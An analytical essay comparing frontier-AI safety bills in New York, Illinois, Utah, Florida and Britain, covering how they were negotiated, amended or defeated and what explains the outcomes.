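Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, got the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through New York's legislature in June 2025. Both were little known outside the state, though Hinton and Bengio supported their bill. As passed, it was stricter than SB 53. It required annual independent audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

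In December Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill back with its text replaced by nearly all of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). New York governors can do this through "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill in exchange for a promise that the legislature will soon pass a second bill amending it. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act if the sponsors refused her changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

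Hochul said in her signing memo that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Industry lobbyists wanted the same outcome, but they argued that state laws should match so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

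Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions in detail. The main differences are as follows.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
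| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Test for which large developers are covered | Spending on computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
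| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The change from spending to revenue leaves out well-funded developers that don't yet sell much. It also leaves out many Chinese companies, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

Judging by Hochul's opening offer, New York would probably have copied SB 53 without the sponsors. In the final round, they kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office in the state's financial regulator. That office can write further rules, which California's law does not let its own agencies do. This may be the sponsors' most important win, because the office could demand more reporting without another vote. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, so it is not yet clear how the office will use that power.

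Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that a law could be stronger than SB 53. In December 2025, those claims were fair about reporting deadlines and fines, but the sponsors had lost the two provisions most likely to stop a dangerous release. Bores lost his primary for Congress after the law was enacted.

### Illinois gets the audits

Illinois enacted the audit requirement seven months after Hochul removed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the third state law of its kind and the first to require annual independent audits. Its sponsors, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, are Democrats with no national profile. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against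 it, and the House passed it unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed similar state efforts before, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. But it couldn't get Congress to override state laws, so it had good reason to want those laws to agree. It now hoped that a few large states with matching laws would create a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

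TechNet still objected, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But the two companies the bill most obviously affected no longer sided with its opponents. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) contrasts this with New York, where the audit rule was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

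Auditors check only whether a company has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

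People who prefer disclosure see less of a problem. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A published framework also gives regulators something to enforce, even if the company wrote it. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the worst failure could be. A fine of up to $3 million may persuade a company to file its reports on time, but it is small compared with the revenue from a new model.

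### The Utah bill the White House called "unfixable"

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, proposed HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the bill created no new agency and no new right to sue. Fiefia cited a poll in which 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

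On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Trump's executive order on state AI laws had made an exception for child safety, but that didn't save a bill that combined child safety with rules for frontier AI. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns. He did not explain them when a reporter asked, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station.

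The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to set the bill aside during debate, and it never got a final vote. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), the speaker, Mike Schultz, said lawmakers would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns. The bill might have failed anyway, but it had reached the House floor, and the memo arrived days before Snider acted.

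### DeSantis wins on data centers and loses on chatbots

Ron DeSantis is by far the best-known backer of any of these state bills, and Florida governors have considerable power. His "AI Bill of Rights" was mainly about children and consumers. It would have required parental consent before a minor could talk to a companion chatbot, which imitates an emotional relationship. It would also have required chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human, and companies could have faced fines of $50,000 (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*).

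The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*, but the House refused to take it up. Its speaker, Danny Perez, thought AI regulation was a federal matter, and the Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill. Governor DeSantis called the legislature back in late April. The House rejected the bill again, along with his proposal on vaccines, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026).

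Perez's House opposed DeSantis on many subjects, so the defeat was not only about AI. But the same House had passed his data-center bill 92 to 16, after lawmakers amended it in the last week of the regular session, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). That law stops utilities from charging other customers for the costs of large new data centers (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). The most obvious difference between the two bills is that the White House had already asked technology companies to protect customers from higher utility bills, while it was actively opposing state rules for AI systems.

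### ControlAI and a hundred parliamentarians

In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI tried to build political support before there was a bill. A team of three wrote to members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures to ask for meetings. At the meetings, they explained why some scientists think advanced AI could cause human extinction. They then asked each member to support a short public statement urging the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties agreed.

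That is an impressive result for three people without a famous spokesperson. It suggests that warnings of extinction can work on politicians face to face, even though such warnings did poorly with the public in the Social Change Lab's trial.

No government bill on frontier AI followed. The Labour Party had promised one in its 2024 election manifesto, before the campaign began, but the plan was still stalled by the summer of 2026. Ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so signing a statement does not let members force a vote. Not all the supporters sat in the Commons, and their total number was equal to only about a sixth of its 650 members.

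The government moved faster on a narrower problem, extending Britain's online safety law to cover AI chatbots after people used xAI's Grok to make fake intimate images. That law already had broad support because it protects children. ControlAI has not yet changed the law, but it may have made a bill on frontier AI more likely, and its supporters would be useful if ministers introduced one.

### The cases side by side

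| Measure | Sponsor | Prominent supporters | Main opponents | What was cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener, state senator | Hinton, Bengio, Musk | Technology industry, Nancy Pelosi | New enforcement division | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Anthropic | TechNet, Chamber of Commerce | Audits and shutdown rule from SB 1047 | Law since January 2026 |
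| New York RAISE Act | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, state legislators | Hinton, Bengio | Technology lobbyists and investors | Audits, release ban, higher fines | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, state legislators | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet | No comparable cuts reported | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia, state representative | Parents' groups | White House | Nothing; leaders set it aside | No final vote |
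| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Tom Leek, state senator, for Governor DeSantis | DeSantis | House speaker, Trump administration | Nothing; the House refused it | Failed twice in 2026 |
| Florida data-center law | Governor DeSantis's proposal | DeSantis | Few in either chamber | Late amendments | Law since July 2026 |
| British frontier AI bill | None yet | More than 100 parliamentarians | Not tested | No text to cut | Government has not introduced it |

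Hinton and Bengio supported one bill that failed and one that became law, so their support doesn't distinguish the bills that passed from those that failed. Public opinion doesn't either, if Fiefia's poll was roughly accurate.

### Did skilled sponsors make the difference?

Wiener's two California bills are the best test of how much a sponsor matters, because he held the same office when he sponsored each of them. Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, so Wiener's skill and position can't explain the difference. They may still have been necessary for the second bill to pass, since a less persistent legislator might have given up after the veto, and one less willing to compromise might have sent Newsom the same bill again.

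Bores and Gounardes negotiated well enough to win back several provisions from a governor who could have vetoed everything, but they couldn't save the audits. In Illinois, two legislators who were no more famous got audits through with almost no opposition, probably because they had OpenAI's support and two earlier laws to copy rather than because they were much better at their jobs.

High office doesn't guarantee success either. DeSantis could call a special session but could not make the House pass his bill. In each state, success depended on whether the sponsor could satisfy whoever could block the bill: Newsom, Hochul, Perez or the leaders of Utah's House. That takes a different skill from attracting attention, although fame may help a sponsor get a meeting.

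People also tend to judge a sponsor's skill by the result. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, observers might now describe Wiener as an idealist who misjudged his political support. A fair test would require rating sponsors' skill before the outcome of their bills is known, for example by their record on other subjects.

### Did the bills pass because they were weak?

The mildness of a bill only partly explains whether it became law. It fits California, where Newsom rejected the stricter bill and signed the milder SB 53, and New York, where Hochul signed only after the sponsors agreed to weaken their bill. But Utah's bill failed even though it was about as mild as SB 53, and Illinois passed a stronger law than either California or New York.

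A better explanation is that bills pass when their opponents accept the text, however strong it is. OpenAI accepted audits in 2026 that the industry had fought a year earlier. In Utah, the White House offered no amendment that would have satisfied it. But this explanation can become circular, because any bill that passes must have been acceptable to the people who could have stopped it. It is useful only if others can tell in advance what those people will accept, as they could from Newsom's expert report in California and Hochul's crossed-out draft in New York.

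Party control is a rival explanation. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states with frontier AI laws, while Republicans held all three in Utah and Florida. Trump's administration had more influence over Republican legislators, who might need his endorsement. Democratic control was not enough to make SB 1047 law, but it may have been close to necessary for passing a frontier AI law while the White House opposed state rules. A Republican state passing such a law over Trump's objections would be strong evidence against this explanation.

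### What so few cases can show

Only five of these bills were state rules for frontier AI, and three became law. Suppose an explanation sorts the five into three that should pass and two that should fail. There are ten ways to do this:

5! ÷ (3! × 2!) = 10

A baseless explanation would therefore match the real results by chance one time in ten, so someone who tried ten of them should expect about one to match. The cases also aren't independent, since New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California.

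Sponsors also choose what to propose. After the veto, Wiener wrote a bill that matched advice the governor had requested, so he had reason to expect a signature. Mild bills may pass more often partly because the legislators who write them have already found out what the governor will sign. Someone who introduces a ban may care more about publicity than passage, in which case its failure is weak evidence of whether the same person could pass an audit bill.

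The choice also hides some cases altogether. MultiState counts only a handful of AI safety bills each session among thousands of state bills on AI. Legislators in other states may have wanted strict rules but dropped the idea after asking their governor or party leaders. To find out how often that happened, researchers would have to interview legislators about bills they decided not to introduce.
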